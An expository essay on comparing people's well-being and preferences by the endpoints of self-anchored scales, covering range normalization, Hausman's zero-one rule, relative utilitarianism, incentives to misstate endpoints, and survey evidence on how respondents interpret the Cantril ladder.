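# Comparing people by their own best and worst: evidence from self-anchored scales and anchoring vignettes

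## What it means to compare people by the ends of a scale

Interpersonal comparison means judging whether one person is better off than another, or whether one person cares more than another about how something turns out. Survey researchers do this with numbered scales, such as the well-known Cantril ladder, which runs from 0, the worst possible life for the respondent, to 10, the best. The polling company Gallup uses it in more than 150 countries. Economists and philosophers use a similar method for preferences. They place each outcome on a scale between a person's own worst and best outcomes, and treat those two ends as equal for everybody. Both methods rely on the ends of the scale to make people's numbers comparable, but one person's worst or best may not match another's.

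Two people who both rate their lives a 7 may be equally well off, or the second person might rate the first person's life an 8. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* that most research on self-reported well-being implicitly assumes that this second case does not occur. The same doubt applies to preferences, because two people who both rate a new bus route 7 on a scale from their own worst outcome to their own best may care about it to very different degrees.

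The *latent level* is the unobserved amount of well-being, health or preference strength that a rating is meant to measure. The *reporting function* is the rule by which a person turns that amount into a number or category. In *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, Goff (2022) writes person i's report as R<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub>(H<sub>i</sub>), where H<sub>i</sub> is the person's latent level and r<sub>i</sub> is a reporting function that can differ between people. Goff requires only that a higher latent level never produce a lower report for the same person. An *endpoint* is the outcome or label at the top or bottom of the scale, and the two endpoints fix where a reporting function starts and stops.

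Survey methodologists use the term *differential item functioning* (DIF), which comes from educational testing, when people or groups at the same latent level give systematically different answers to the same question. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that studies how to improve well-being, illustrates this with two people, Peter and Anna. Peter uses larger numbers than Anna at any given level of well-being, so a 6 from Peter means a worse life than a 6 from Anna. *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) argues that random differences of this kind average out in a large sample, but differences shared by a whole country or age group do not. Averaging does not help someone who has to choose between Peter and Anna themselves.

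Some uses of ratings need no such comparison. A lottery draw, for example, spreads different reporting functions evenly across winners and people who played and lost. Goff shows that if the winners report higher satisfaction, the difference reveals the direction of the effect of winning, provided that winning does not change how people use the scale and that the effect has the same sign for everyone. This result does not justify ranking groups by their average happiness.

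### Range normalization

The simplest way to put people on a common footing by their endpoints is *range normalization*:

normalized value of an outcome = (its value − value of the worst) / (value of the best − value of the worst)

Each person's worst outcome is scored 0, their best is scored 1, and every other outcome is scored by how far it lies between the two. Philosophers call this the zero-one rule. Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes it as assigning 1 to the top and 0 to the bottom of everybody's utility function. If a person spaces the rungs of a 0–10 ladder evenly, their answer on the ladder is this score multiplied by 10.

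A hypothetical common scale of latent well-being from 0 to 100, which no survey has, shows how the endpoints affect people's answers. On this scale, A's worst possible life is at 20 and A's best is at 80, while B's are at 0 and 100. If both people are at 65, A reports (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75, or 7.5 on the ladder, and B reports 6.5, so their answers differ by a full step even though their well-being is equal. If both people instead answer 7, A is at 62 and B is at 70.

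A rates more generously than B only above a latent level of 50, where both people answer 5. Below that point the error reverses. If both answer 2, A is at 32 and B is at 20. Subtracting a constant from all of A's answers would therefore not make them comparable with B's, because one step on the ladder covers 6 latent units for A and 10 for B. Benjamin and colleagues separate a *shift*, which makes a person's numbers higher or lower throughout, from a *stretch*, which spreads them out more or less, and A differs from B in both.

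The stretch causes errors when someone adds up different people's gains and losses. Suppose a plan would raise A by 12 latent units and lower B by 15, a net loss of 3. A's rating would rise by 2 steps and B's would fall by 1.5, so the ratings would show a net gain of half a step. A pure shift would not cause this error, because it cancels out when the rating before is subtracted from the rating after.

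Adding up utilities therefore requires a common unit but not a common zero. Caradonna and Raines (2026) build a theory on this point in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. In their opening example, the unit is an extra amount of one good, which adds the same quantity to everyone's utility however much they already have. Under range normalization, the unit is each person's whole distance from worst to best. Relative utilitarianism is the rule that adds up range-normalized utilities. Caradonna and Raines show that it uses one of several consistent choices of unit for people whose preferences over gambles follow expected utility theory. The other choices will generally rank society's options differently, and preferences alone do not determine which to use.

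Economists still have a good reason to like the formula. A person's choices among gambles fix utilities only up to an arbitrary zero and unit, so if the function u describes the choices, a·u + b does too for any positive a. The formula gives the same result for both functions, because b cancels within the numerator and within the denominator, and a then cancels between them. But if person A's range really is 60 units and person B's really is 100, the same cancellation removes that difference.

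This problem also arises for an AI system that serves many people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) observes that aligning a system whose decisions affect more than one person means reconciling divergent preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) models each user's utilities as numbers between 0 and 1, but the alignment methods it studies use only data on which of two alternatives a user prefers. One way to measure how strong those preferences are is to ask each person to name a best and a worst outcome and place other outcomes between them.

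All the arithmetic so far assumes that the steps on the scale are evenly spaced. Plant compares reporting functions to measuring sticks, which can be crooked as well as different in length. Two people with identical endpoints will still differ in their ratings if one of them makes the steps near the ends larger than the steps in the middle. The evidence on spacing is fairly reassuring, though thin. Plant cites an experiment in which people rated their own height between "very short" and "very tall". The ratings correlated at 0.8 with measured height, and the relation was effectively linear. In a pilot survey of 128 British adults by the Happier Lives Institute, 56.2% picked a straight line as the best picture of how they rate their life satisfaction, although people may not know how they do it. Benjamin and colleagues find that the ratings of one demographic group translate into those of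 another along nearly straight lines. This is limited evidence of even spacing, because two groups that spaced their steps unevenly in the same way would produce the same result.

### Whose best, and whose worst?

A's rating depends on how A interprets the ends of the scale, such as "the happiest a person could be". The best and worst could be what is *conceivable for anyone*, what is *attainable for A* given A's health, talents and circumstances, or, more narrowly, what A has *experienced* so far. The table applies each reading to A, keeping A's latent level at 65 and also assuming that A's life has so far ranged between 40 and 70.

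| Reading of the endpoints | A's worst | A's best | A's rating | Latent units per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceivable for anyone | 0 | 100 | 6.5 | 10 |
| Attainable for A | 20 | 80 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Experienced by A | 40 | 70 | 8.3 | 3 |

A's answer agrees with B's only in the top row, because both people have the same endpoints there. This assumes that they have the same idea of what is conceivable.

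Survey designers have written questions close to each reading. The World Database of Happiness, an archive of survey questions and results, lists a ladder whose ends are the "best imaginable" and "worst imaginable", without specifying for whom. Another ladder there runs from the worst life "you might reasonably expect to have" to the best you might expect. *Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment (ACSA)* describes a scale with experienced endpoints, which Jan Bernheim developed in 1983 to follow the quality of life of cancer patients. Respondents first recall the best and worst periods of their lives, then rate their present satisfaction against them. The version in the World Database of Happiness' *Measures of Happiness* runs from −5 to +5. Cantril's phrase "best possible life for you" points towards the attainable reading, though people also interpret it in other ways.

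All of these except perhaps the "imaginable" ladder are *self-anchored*, which *Self-Anchoring Scales* (2010) defines as requiring respondents to define the ends of a dimension individually and then rate themselves between them. The alternative is a *fixed verbal endpoint*, such as "completely satisfied" or the "Highest level possible" that Benjamin and colleagues print at the top of their slider. Everyone sees the same words, but each respondent must still decide how satisfied "completely" is, so the words may not mark the same latent level for everyone. Researchers should treat differences in respondents' endpoints as a fault on a fixed verbal scale but as part of the design on a self-anchored one.

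The fault appears to be common. In a pilot, the Happier Lives Institute asked people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 ("extremely dissatisfied") to 10 ("extremely satisfied"), and later asked what they had taken 0 and 10 to mean. For the top, 34.4% chose the most satisfied that any human could be and 42.2% the most satisfied that they personally could become. For the bottom, 47.7% chose the human limit and 33.6% the personal one. Only 70% gave both ends the same scope, so a fair number of people seem to have used a human limit at one end and a personal limit at the other. Some people probably made up their answers, as the institute suspects that the question made them supply a definition they had not thought about while rating their lives. The groups that chose the most popular definitions had similar average satisfaction, but the pilot was too small to test whether wider endpoints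 pull ratings towards the middle, as the table implies they should.

*Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares life satisfaction questions with Cantril's ladder in three international surveys. The two formats produce different distributions of answers and different rankings of countries. The endpoints are one of several possible causes, since the questions also differ in other wording and the pattern of disagreement varies across countries and surveys.

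### Measurement and fairness

The statement that everyone's best and worst are equal raises two separate questions. The first is whether different people's endpoints lie at the same latent level, which is a question of *measurement*. For A and B they do not, by construction. Plant thinks that for real people they roughly do, at least for feelings. He argues that respondents who want to be understood will look for the interpretation that others are most likely to choose, much as two strangers who must meet in a city without arranging it will both think of the main station. The obvious choice is an evenly spaced scale that runs between the realistic limits of the thing in question. Plant concedes that those limits can vary by group. For example, a Dutchman and an Albanian will probably mean different heights by "very tall". But he expects the highs and lows of feeling to be much the same in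 every society, because people share a biology and most have seen or felt love and bereavement.

This argument is reasonable for a question like "How happy are you, from 0 to 10?", but weaker for a ladder that ends at the best possible life *for you*. A cooperative respondent should use personal limits on that ladder, as the question asks, and then A's ladder really will be shorter than B's.

Whether people's endpoints should count equally even if they lie at different levels is a question of fairness. Range normalization counts each latent unit of A's well-being as 1/60 of a full range and each unit of B's as 1/100, so A's units weigh two-thirds more. Someone might accept that for the same reason that elections give one vote each to people who care intensely and people who barely care. Someone else might object that it is unfair to B, who has more to gain and lose. It may also matter whether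 A's range is narrow because an illness caps A's best possible life at 80 or because A has a calm temperament, but the endpoints are the same in both cases. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences and that it is unfair. Even people who want everyone to have an equal say can reject the rule. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, for example, argues for equalizing the variance of each person's utilities instead of the range.

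Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. Caradonna and Raines ask when a planner is justified in treating people's utilities as sharing a unit, and they say they take no view on what each person literally feels. Plant asks only whether ratings measure feelings on a common scale, and sets aside what well-being is. Suppose anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of a fictional person whom every respondent rates, proved that A's top rung stands at 80. A planner would then know that A at 7 is worse off than B at 7, but would still have to decide whether one step on A's scale should count as much as one step on B's.

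## Arguments for and against treating everyone's best and worst as equal

Hausman objects to the zero-one rule, but he first argues that many economists and philosophers are committed to it. His 1995 paper *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* attacks the preference-satisfaction theory of well-being. On that theory, people are well off to the extent that the world is as they want it to be, whatever they happen to feel about it. Weintraub, whose 1996 reply borrows Hausman's title, breaks his argument into three premises:

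1. The zero-one rule is the only way to compare how far different people have what they prefer.
2. The zero-one rule is unfair.
3. If a theory of well-being does not allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people, the theory is untenable.

Together these imply that well-being is not preference satisfaction. Most of Hausman's effort goes into showing that the zero-one rule is the only option.

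### From preferences to the zero-one rule

Suppose a planner knows only the order in which two people, Ana and Ben, each rank all possible outcomes. The planner can identify the top and bottom of each ranking, but if Ana and Ben are both somewhere in the middle, cannot tell which of them is higher up their own ranking. Counting the outcomes below each of them does not help, because the count depends on how finely the planner divides outcomes. A holiday by the sea is one outcome, or ten if the planner lists ten beaches separately. If gambles also count as outcomes, there are infinitely many above and below any middle position.

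The planner therefore needs *cardinal* utilities, which measure the distances between outcomes as well as their order. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence*, describes the standard way to get them from choices. Ana's utility for any outcome G is the probability p at which she is indifferent between having G for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of her best outcome and chance 1 − p of her worst. If she is indifferent between G and a coin toss between her best and worst, her utility for G is 0.5. The distance from her worst outcome to G and the distance from G to her best are then in the ratio p to 1 − p. Sevilla notes that this last step assumes that Ana chooses between gambles so as to maximize her expected well-being, which is not part of expected utility theory.

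The utilities also have to be *bounded*, meaning they have a top and a bottom. If Ana and Ben could always imagine something better and something worse, the distances above and below each of them would be infinite. With bounded cardinal utilities, the planner can say what fraction of the way from bottom to top each person is. Hausman thinks comparing these fractions is then the only correct method.

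He sets the two tops equal because neither person can get any more preference satisfaction, not because doing so is fair. If Ana is at the top of her ranking, everything is as she would have it. Someone who insists that Ben gets more out of being at his top must be thinking of something else, such as joy or intensity of feeling, which the theory has ruled out as a measure of well-being. The same reasoning applies at the bottom. Sevilla restates the point in terms of evidence, arguing that if a comparison requires only information about choices, and two people are both at their best choice, nothing could put one above the other.

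Another way to compare Ana and Ben is to ask people which of the two they would rather be, taking on that person's preferences as well as their circumstances. The economist Kenneth Arrow called these judgements of extended sympathy. Hausman objects that people may want to be Ben for reasons unrelated to how well off he is, such as admiration. If they want to be Ana because they think she is better off, they have already made the comparison, and their preference cannot be the basis for it. Sevilla similarly objects that the method assumes perfectly sympathetic preferences, and so takes for granted the knowledge of other minds it was meant to replace.

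### Is the rule unfair, and would that matter?

Hausman's range covers everything a person has conceived of, not just the options available to them. Someone whose range runs from 0 to 100 on a latent scale, and whose life is at 65, scores 0.65. If they read a novel and come to imagine a life at 130, their score drops to 0.5, although nothing else about their life has changed. The rule therefore counts people as worse off if they are good at imagining bliss and better off if they are good at imagining misery. Hausman accepts that this is implausible as a verdict on well-being, but he blames the preference-satisfaction theory, which he thinks implies the rule.

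Sevilla gives a simpler counterexample, in which John is depressed even at his best choice while another man is quite happy at his. The zero-one rule puts them at the same level. A defender might reply that nobody could be depressed at their own best choice, but Sevilla points out that this reply relies on a claim about how choices relate to moods. People who adopted the rule to avoid making claims about other people's minds cannot use that reply. The example seems decisive against the rule as a measure of well-being, but it does not count against the rule as a measure of preference satisfaction, so Hausman can welcome examples of this kind.

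Weintraub concentrates on the first and third premises. She holds that Hausman's arguments fail to establish the first, that the zero-one rule is the only method of comparison. One possible objection is that "both fully satisfied" does not imply "equally satisfied". A full cup and a full bucket are both full, but the bucket holds more. Hausman would answer that a preference ranking contains only positions, with nothing that corresponds to volume. But this answer may show only that preferences cannot rank two people's top positions against each other, which is weaker than showing that those positions are equal.

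List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, calls a claim *underdetermined* when the evidence fits both it and rival claims that contradict it. A scheme that gives Ana a range of 20 and Ben a range of 100 predicts the same choices as one that gives both a range of 1, so evidence from choices leaves the equality of their ranges underdetermined. List is writing about utility as something people experience, and he notes that Hausman's argument concerns preference satisfaction instead. Hausman's defence therefore depends on preference satisfaction being only a matter of position in a ranking. Anyone who thinks that some people's preferences are stronger than others' will not accept that.

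Sevilla's other point is about the third premise, that a theory of well-being is untenable if it does not allow acceptable comparisons. She argues that this premise, if correct, can also be used to undermine other plausible conceptions of the good. Hedonism, the view that well-being is pleasure minus pain, looks vulnerable because nobody has direct access to another person's pleasures, and Sevilla considers the problem of measuring them unsolved. Because the premise threatens so many theories, it is a weak reason to give up one of them in particular.

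List thinks that comparisons between people are possible even though the evidence underdetermines them. People can make them by giving certain states of affairs a normative significance, or by assuming a fixed link between utility and something observable. Range normalization is most defensible as a normative decision by a society to count each person's distance from worst to best equally. Anchoring vignettes instead depend on the empirical assumption that everyone perceives the fictional person in a vignette as equally well off.

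### Relative utilitarianism and its axioms

Economists have mostly defended the normative version, in the form of relative utilitarianism, the sum of range-normalized utilities. Dhillon and Mertens derived it from axioms in 1999, and Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, reach the same rule from axioms that are easier to interpret. They begin with three requirements on a planner:

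- The planner's ranking of outcomes and gambles follows expected utility theory.
- If everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does the planner, and if someone also strictly prefers x, the planner does too.
- If people swapped preferences with each other, the planner's ranking would stay the same. This is *anonymity*.

Arrow's impossibility theorem, the founding result of social choice theory, shows that no rule can meet weaker versions of these three requirements and two further ones all at once. The two further requirements are that the planner must ignore people's preferences about options not on the current menu (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*), and that removing an option from the menu must not change how the planner ranks the rest (*menu independence*).

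Peitler and Schlag avoid the problem by relaxing either menu independence or the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They call an option *comparable* to a set of others if, for each person, some gamble over the others is as good as that option. In effect, the option lies within everyone's range. If the planner relaxes menu independence, the ranking may depend on the menu, but removing a comparable option must not change it. A planner who instead relaxes the independence of irrelevant alternatives may consider preferences about options off the menu, except those that are comparable. Under either approach, an option can affect how the others are ranked only if it extends someone's range.

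If there are at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, each change leaves exactly one rule. Relaxing menu independence leads to a sum of utilities normalized over the menu, while relaxing the independence of irrelevant alternatives leads to Dhillon and Mertens's rule, which sums utilities normalized over every possible alternative in the setting. Dhillon and Mertens required less, because their planner ignores an outside option only if it is *redundant*, meaning that a single gamble over the others is exactly as good as that option for everybody. They also needed a technical continuity axiom, and their theorem does not cover groups in which some people have identical or opposite preferences.

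In an example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce, the choice between menu and setting decides whether a child lives. Four of five children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness, dies under x and recovers under y. If x and y are the whole menu, each of the four healthy children scores x at 1 and y at 0, so x wins by 4 to 1. If the scores instead cover the whole setting, including imaginable outcomes in which one of the healthy children dies, an extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of each child's range, and y wins easily. Peitler and Schlag recommend normalizing over the whole setting for public policy. They prefer the menu for bargaining, where a fair share depends on what the parties could agree to.

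The proof does not assume that people at their best are equally well off. A theorem of John Harsanyi's implies that a planner who meets the first two requirements must add up people's utilities with some set of weights, but it does not determine the weights. To find them, Peitler and Schlag imagine options that are each best for one person and worst for everyone else. Ana's option gives her 1 and Ben 0, and Ben's gives the reverse. The two options differ only in who wins and what the options are called. Under the axioms, neither difference can affect the planner's ranking, so the planner must be indifferent, which is possible only if Ana's weight equals Ben's.

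The planner treats Ana and Ben equally, and is indifferent because preferences are the only information available and Ana's and Ben's preferences over these two options are mirror images. If the planner learned that Ana's range covers 20 latent units and Ben's covers 100, anonymity in Peitler and Schlag's sense would forbid using that information. Someone who finds this wrong can still believe in impartiality and object only to a rule that uses nothing but preferences. The sum equates the lengths of the two ranges. It does not require Ana's top to be level with Ben's, since adding a constant to all of Ana's utilities would not change the ranking of any two policies.

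Caradonna and Raines derive relative utilitarianism from a choice of unit. In their example the outcomes are gambles over money prizes, so everyone agrees on which prize is best and which is worst. They use a fixed amount of probability moved from the worst prize to the best as the common unit. If such a move adds the same amount to everyone's utility, then everyone's utility range has the same length, and adding up the utilities gives relative utilitarianism.

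Their example is also more favourable than most real cases. On a self-anchored scale, Ana's best outcome may be quite different from Ben's, and may even be his worst. Caradonna and Raines show that no common unit exists if there is even one point from which no change would please everybody. If the only possible outcomes were gambles between two policies on which Ana and Ben disagreed, every change that helped one would hurt the other, so their utilities would not be comparable in this sense. Peitler and Schlag's menu rule can still be applied in that case, but it produces a tie.

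### How a person's range sets their weight

Suppose Ana values policy P at 60 and policy Q at 50 in latent units. Her endpoints are 40 and 60, so P is the best thing that could happen to her. Ben values P at 40 and Q at 55. If the latent units are comparable, Q has the higher total, 105 to 100.

Ana's normalized utilities are 1 for P and 0.5 for Q. Ben's depend on where his endpoints are:

| Ben's worst and best | Ben's utilities (P, Q) | Sum for P | Sum for Q | Product for P | Product for Q |
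|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100 | 0.40, 0.55 | **1.40** | 1.05 | **0.40** | 0.28 |
| 0 and 60 | 0.67, 0.92 | **1.67** | 1.42 | **0.67** | 0.46 |
| 40 and 100 | 0, 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.75 | 0 | **0.13** |
| 40 and 60 | 0, 0.75 | 1.00 | **1.25** | 0 | **0.38** |

Bold marks the winner under each method. Ben's feelings about P and Q don't change across the four rows, but the sum favours P in the first three and Q in the last. Moving from P to Q, Ana loses 10 of her 20 units, or 0.5 of her range, and Ben gains 15 units, or 15 divided by his range. Q therefore wins only if his range is shorter than 30. If his range is 100, each of his latent units counts a fifth as much as one of Ana's, so his gain of 15 units counts for less than her loss of 10.

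The second row also shows that a person's score can rise while their preference counts for less in the decision. If Ben starts with endpoints of 40 and 60 and then realises that his life could go as badly as 0, his score for Q rises from 0.75 to 0.92. But the gap between his scores for Q and P shrinks from 0.75 to 0.25, so the decision goes against him.

Peitler and Schlag give the example of a monopolist that sells to students and adults. If it may set separate prices, students pay $20 and adults $35. Otherwise everyone pays $30. The single price lowers the students' consumer surplus (what buyers would have paid minus what they do pay) from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000. Total surplus is higher under the single price, but normalization reverses this ranking if the two groups are equally large. The students' surplus could range from nothing to $40,000 and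 the adults' from nothing to $245,000, so on the normalized scale the single price lowers the students' surplus from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to only 0.33. A dollar of surplus for the students therefore counts about six times as much as a dollar for the adults. Peitler and Schlag welcome this, because the adults would not in practice compensate the students. Someone who thinks that a dollar matters equally to both groups will see it as a distortion.

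Multiplying the normalized utilities instead of adding them removes part of the problem. The size of Ben's range can't change which product is larger, because it divides his scores for P and Q equally. With his worst fixed at 0, P wins whether his best is 60, 100 or 1,000. His worst outcome still matters, because the product depends on how far each policy lies above it. The winner changes from P to Q when his worst rises above 25.

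The product is called the Nash social welfare function, after John Nash's work on bargaining. Caradonna and Raines show that it also amounts to adding up utilities in a common unit, once each person's utility is replaced by the logarithm of its distance from the worst prize. One unit is then a change that multiplies a person's distance from the worst prize by a fixed factor, which is the same for everyone. They find that when preferences over gambles are diverse enough, the only valid methods are weighted sums of ordinary expected utilities, the product, and mixtures of the two. Relative utilitarianism is one of the weighted sums.

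### Incentives to misstate the endpoints

When the planner adds up scores, people have a reason to lie about their best and worst, because claiming a narrower range gives them more influence. Suppose Ben's true endpoints are 0 and 100, so that P wins by 1.40 to 1.05. If he says they are 35 and 60, his scores become 0.2 for P and 0.8 for Q, and Q wins by 1.30 to 1.20. He has reported his values for both policies truthfully and lied only about how much better or worse things could be for him.

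Ana can do the same. She does best by reporting her worst outcome as 50, the value she gets from Q, so that P scores 1 and Q scores 0. Ben does best by reporting 40 and 55, his values for the two policies, as his worst and best. The policies then tie at 1 each. If everyone in a larger group did this, the method would become a simple majority vote, and the planner would learn nothing about how much anybody cared. Range voting, in which voters score each candidate between 0 and 1 and the highest total wins, has the same weakness. A voter who cares only about which of two front-runners wins does best to give one of them 1 and the other 0.

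A planner could instead normalize over the menu, so nobody has to state endpoints. With two policies on the menu, this immediately produces the majority vote. With more, whoever writes the menu can influence the result. Suppose someone adds a policy R that Ana values at 50 and Ben at 0. R has no chance of winning, but it stretches Ben's range from 15 units to 55. P and Q had been tied, but P now wins by 1.73 to 1.00. An R that Ana valued at 55 and Ben at 45 would have changed nothing, because it lies within both ranges.

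When the planner multiplies scores, Ben gains nothing by misstating his best outcome, but misstating his worst becomes more powerful. If he says his worst possible outcome is 40, he in effect vetoes P, because his score for it is 0 and so the product is 0 whatever anyone else thinks of it. If Ana also vetoes Q by saying her worst is 50, both products are 0 and the method cannot rank the policies.

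Lying can backfire if people must state their endpoints once and keep them for many decisions. Ben's claim that his range runs from 40 to 55 helps him get Q. But if a later choice is between outcomes he values at 70 and 90, both score 1 because they are above his stated best, so his scores don't affect the choice. How much this would deter lying depends on how well people can foresee later decisions and whether they may revise their endpoints.

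Honest people can produce the same distortions unintentionally. If a person whose life has ranged from 40 to 70 takes "worst" and "best" to mean the extremes of their own life, each of their latent units adds more than three times as much to the sum as a latent unit of someone who answers with 0 and 100 in mind.

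## How people fill in the ends of Cantril's ladder

Honest answers distort a comparison only if people put different things at the ends of the scale. In his 1965 study of 14 countries, Hadley Cantril, the social psychologist who devised the ladder, had interviewers ask people to describe their best and worst possible lives before they gave a number.

### Hopes and fears in 14 countries

*Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin, 1974) reprints Cantril's script. The interviewer first asked what the respondent wished and hoped for in the future, and what their life would look like "in the best possible light". If the respondent got stuck, the interviewer could ask what was missing for them to be happy. The interviewer also had to ask "Anything else?", and then asked similar questions about fears and worries. After these questions, the interviewer showed a picture of the ladder,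 explained its two ends and asked where the respondent stood now. While asking, the interviewer moved a finger rapidly up and down the ladder, presumably to avoid pointing at any one step.

Cantril sorted the hopes into nine categories. The table shows the percentage of people in seven of the countries who mentioned each of the five most common categories around 1960.

| Country | Economic | Family | Health | Values and character | Job or work |
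|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic | 95 | 39 | 17 | 15 | 25 |
| India | 70 | 39 | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| Israel | 80 | 76 | 47 | 29 | 35 |
| Nigeria | 90 | 76 | 45 | 42 | 19 |
| Philippines | 60 | 52 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| United States | 65 | 47 | 48 | 20 | 10 |
| West Germany | 85 | 27 | 46 | 11 | 10 |

People's fears covered similar topics to their hopes, although health came up more often. People rarely mentioned war, political freedom or social equality when describing their hopes. Easterlin (2001) reports in *Income and Happiness* that fewer than one person in twenty did so on average.

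Easterlin concludes that researchers can compare the ladder answers of large groups, because most people everywhere judge their lives by the same few things. He does not extend this conclusion to individuals. The inference seems hasty even for groups, because two people can both have economic hopes but want very different things. One American in Cantril's study, a 28-year-old lawyer, wanted music and dancing lessons for the children and a country club membership. Cantril remarked that people in less developed areas had modest material aspirations by comparison.

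Easterlin relied on this difference in his 1974 paper. He had found that people in rich countries were not clearly happier than people in poor ones, and suggested that the material standards people judge their lives by rise with national income. If that is right, the top of a typical American's ladder was higher than the top of a typical Indian's, although both named economic hopes more than anything else. Cantril's categories show that people's ladders measured similar things, but they give little information about how far apart the top and bottom of each ladder were.

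The hopes are also an incomplete description of anyone's best life, because people who are asked what they hope for tend to mention what they lack. Only 4% of Indians mentioned health, but the other 96% presumably also wanted to be healthy in their best possible life. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* reports rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the hopes and the steps people chose. People who named an economic hope tended to place themselves lower on the ladder (−0.27). People who wanted things to stay as they were had in effect put their present life at the top, and they tended to place themselves higher (+0.49).

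### The ladder without the description

Gallup keeps Cantril's picture of a ladder and the phrase "best possible life for you", but does not ask people to describe that life. Its interviewers ask which step people stand on now, and then which step they expect to stand on in about five years. Nobody records what respondents imagined at the two ends, or whether they thought about the ends at all.

Gallup then applies the same cut-offs to everyone. People are "thriving" if they choose 7 or higher for the present and 8 or higher for the future, "suffering" if they choose 4 or lower for both, and "struggling" otherwise. Gallup chose these cut-offs by checking how ladder answers relate to health problems and daily feelings in its international data. That is a good reason to trust the cut-offs on average, but they can still misclassify individuals. A and B in the earlier example are equally well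 off but would answer 7.5 and 6.5 if half steps were allowed. Even if both expected to reach an 8 in five years, Gallup would call A thriving and B struggling.

Gallup has classified less than 1% of people in Denmark as suffering, compared with 40% in Zimbabwe. A gap that large would be hard to explain if people judged their lives only against what was normal in their own country. Danes and Zimbabweans probably share at least part of their idea of the best and worst possible life, though only a method such as anchoring vignettes could show how much.

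### How the picture of a ladder affects the top

A 2022 experiment run from Sweden tested whether the ladder itself changes what people put at the top. The researchers analysed answers from 1,581 British adults recruited through Prolific, an online panel. Each person saw one of five wordings and rated their own life from 0 to 10. They then wrote five short descriptions of what the ends of the scale had meant to them, and said which level they would prefer.

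| Wording | Mentions a ladder | Mentions "bottom" and "top" | What 10 represents | People | Link to social status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantril ladder | Yes | Yes | Best possible life | 329 | 0.54 |
| No ladder | No | Yes | Best possible life | 361 | 0.43 |
| No bottom or top | No | No | Best possible life | 298 | 0.43 |
| Happiness | No | No | Happiest possible life | 304 | 0.31 |
| Harmony | No | No | Most harmonious life | 289 | 0.35 |

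With the original ladder, 17.3% of the words people used to describe the top appeared in standard dictionaries of power and money words. Removing the ladder lowered this share by 6.0 percentage points, and also removing "bottom" and "top" lowered it by a total of 10.3 points, to about 7%. The harmony wording produced the lowest share, 12 points below the original ladder. People who saw the ladder wrote more about being rich and successful, while those who saw the same question without it wrote more about financial security, health and family. The description most typical of the ladder group was "Rich, Network connections, Privileged, Wealthy, Upper class".

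The effect of the ladder alone was modest. The researchers trained a model to tell from a person's descriptions whether they had seen the ladder. Given one person from each group, it would identify the one who had seen the ladder about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 85% for telling the ladder group from the harmony group. The word counts are crude because the power dictionary includes "own" and "order", so someone who hoped for "my own house" would add to the count. Short descriptions of this kind also have no natural baseline, so, as the researchers point out, 17.3% means little by itself, and only the differences between the wordings are informative.

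The 6-point difference is more trustworthy than the 10.3-point one. The researchers randomly assigned people to the first two wordings on 1 February and to the other three on 1 March, so the groups behind the larger difference were also recruited a month apart. The gap may not matter much, because all five groups were similar in age, sex, employment and social status.

The last column of the table shows how closely people's ratings of their own lives tracked where they placed themselves in society, after adjusting for age and gender. The link was strongest with the original ladder. But the first two figures each have a standard error of 0.05, so chance could account for the gap between them. The gap between the ladder and the happiness wording is about three standard errors, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

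In three of the five groups, 10 stood for the best possible life, but what people imagined at 10 depended partly on whether the question mentioned a ladder. Researchers who compare two people's ratings should therefore at least use the same wording for both. The same wording would not guarantee equal endpoints, because a picture of a ladder may make one person think of wealth more strongly than it does another.

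### People who do not want the top

The answers about preferred levels are more troubling for range normalization. People who saw the ladder preferred a level of 8.39 on average, and those who saw the question without it preferred 8.87. Fewer than half chose 10 under any wording, and fewer than a third did with the original ladder. The researchers could not explain this, but they doubt carelessness was the cause, since the survey was short, people had passed an attention check and their written descriptions made sense.

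Taken literally, the answer is a contradiction, because if 10 is the best possible life for someone, no other life should appeal to them more. People may have taken 10 to mean the most of something, such as money or status, and not wanted that much of it. This fits the lower figure for the ladder, which made people think more about wealth. But it can't be the whole explanation, because most people also preferred a level below the top on the happiness and harmony scales. Some may have thought a perfect life unrealistic and named the level they would settle for, or may have felt greedy asking for a 10.

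These explanations have different consequences. Suppose Ana most wants the life she rates an 8, Ben most wants the life he rates a 10, and both get the life they want. A planner who divided their answers by 10 would score Ana 0.8 and Ben 1, and would wrongly conclude that Ana could still gain. By Hausman's argument for equal tops, both should score 1, because step 8 is the top of Ana's own ranking.

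If Ana really thinks a 10 would be worse for her than an 8, the planner should score step 8 as 1 and the steps above it lower. If she only thinks a 10 is out of reach, scoring 8 as 1 would change the top of her scale from her best conceivable life to her best attainable one. If she was just being modest, 10 is still her best and the original score was correct. The choice matters even when she is well below the top. With her worst still at 0, a present rating of 6 becomes 0.6 if she was being modest, but 0.75 if the scale ends at her best attainable life. One way to tell these cases apart would be to ask whether she would turn down a 10 if neither she nor anyone else had to give anything up for it.

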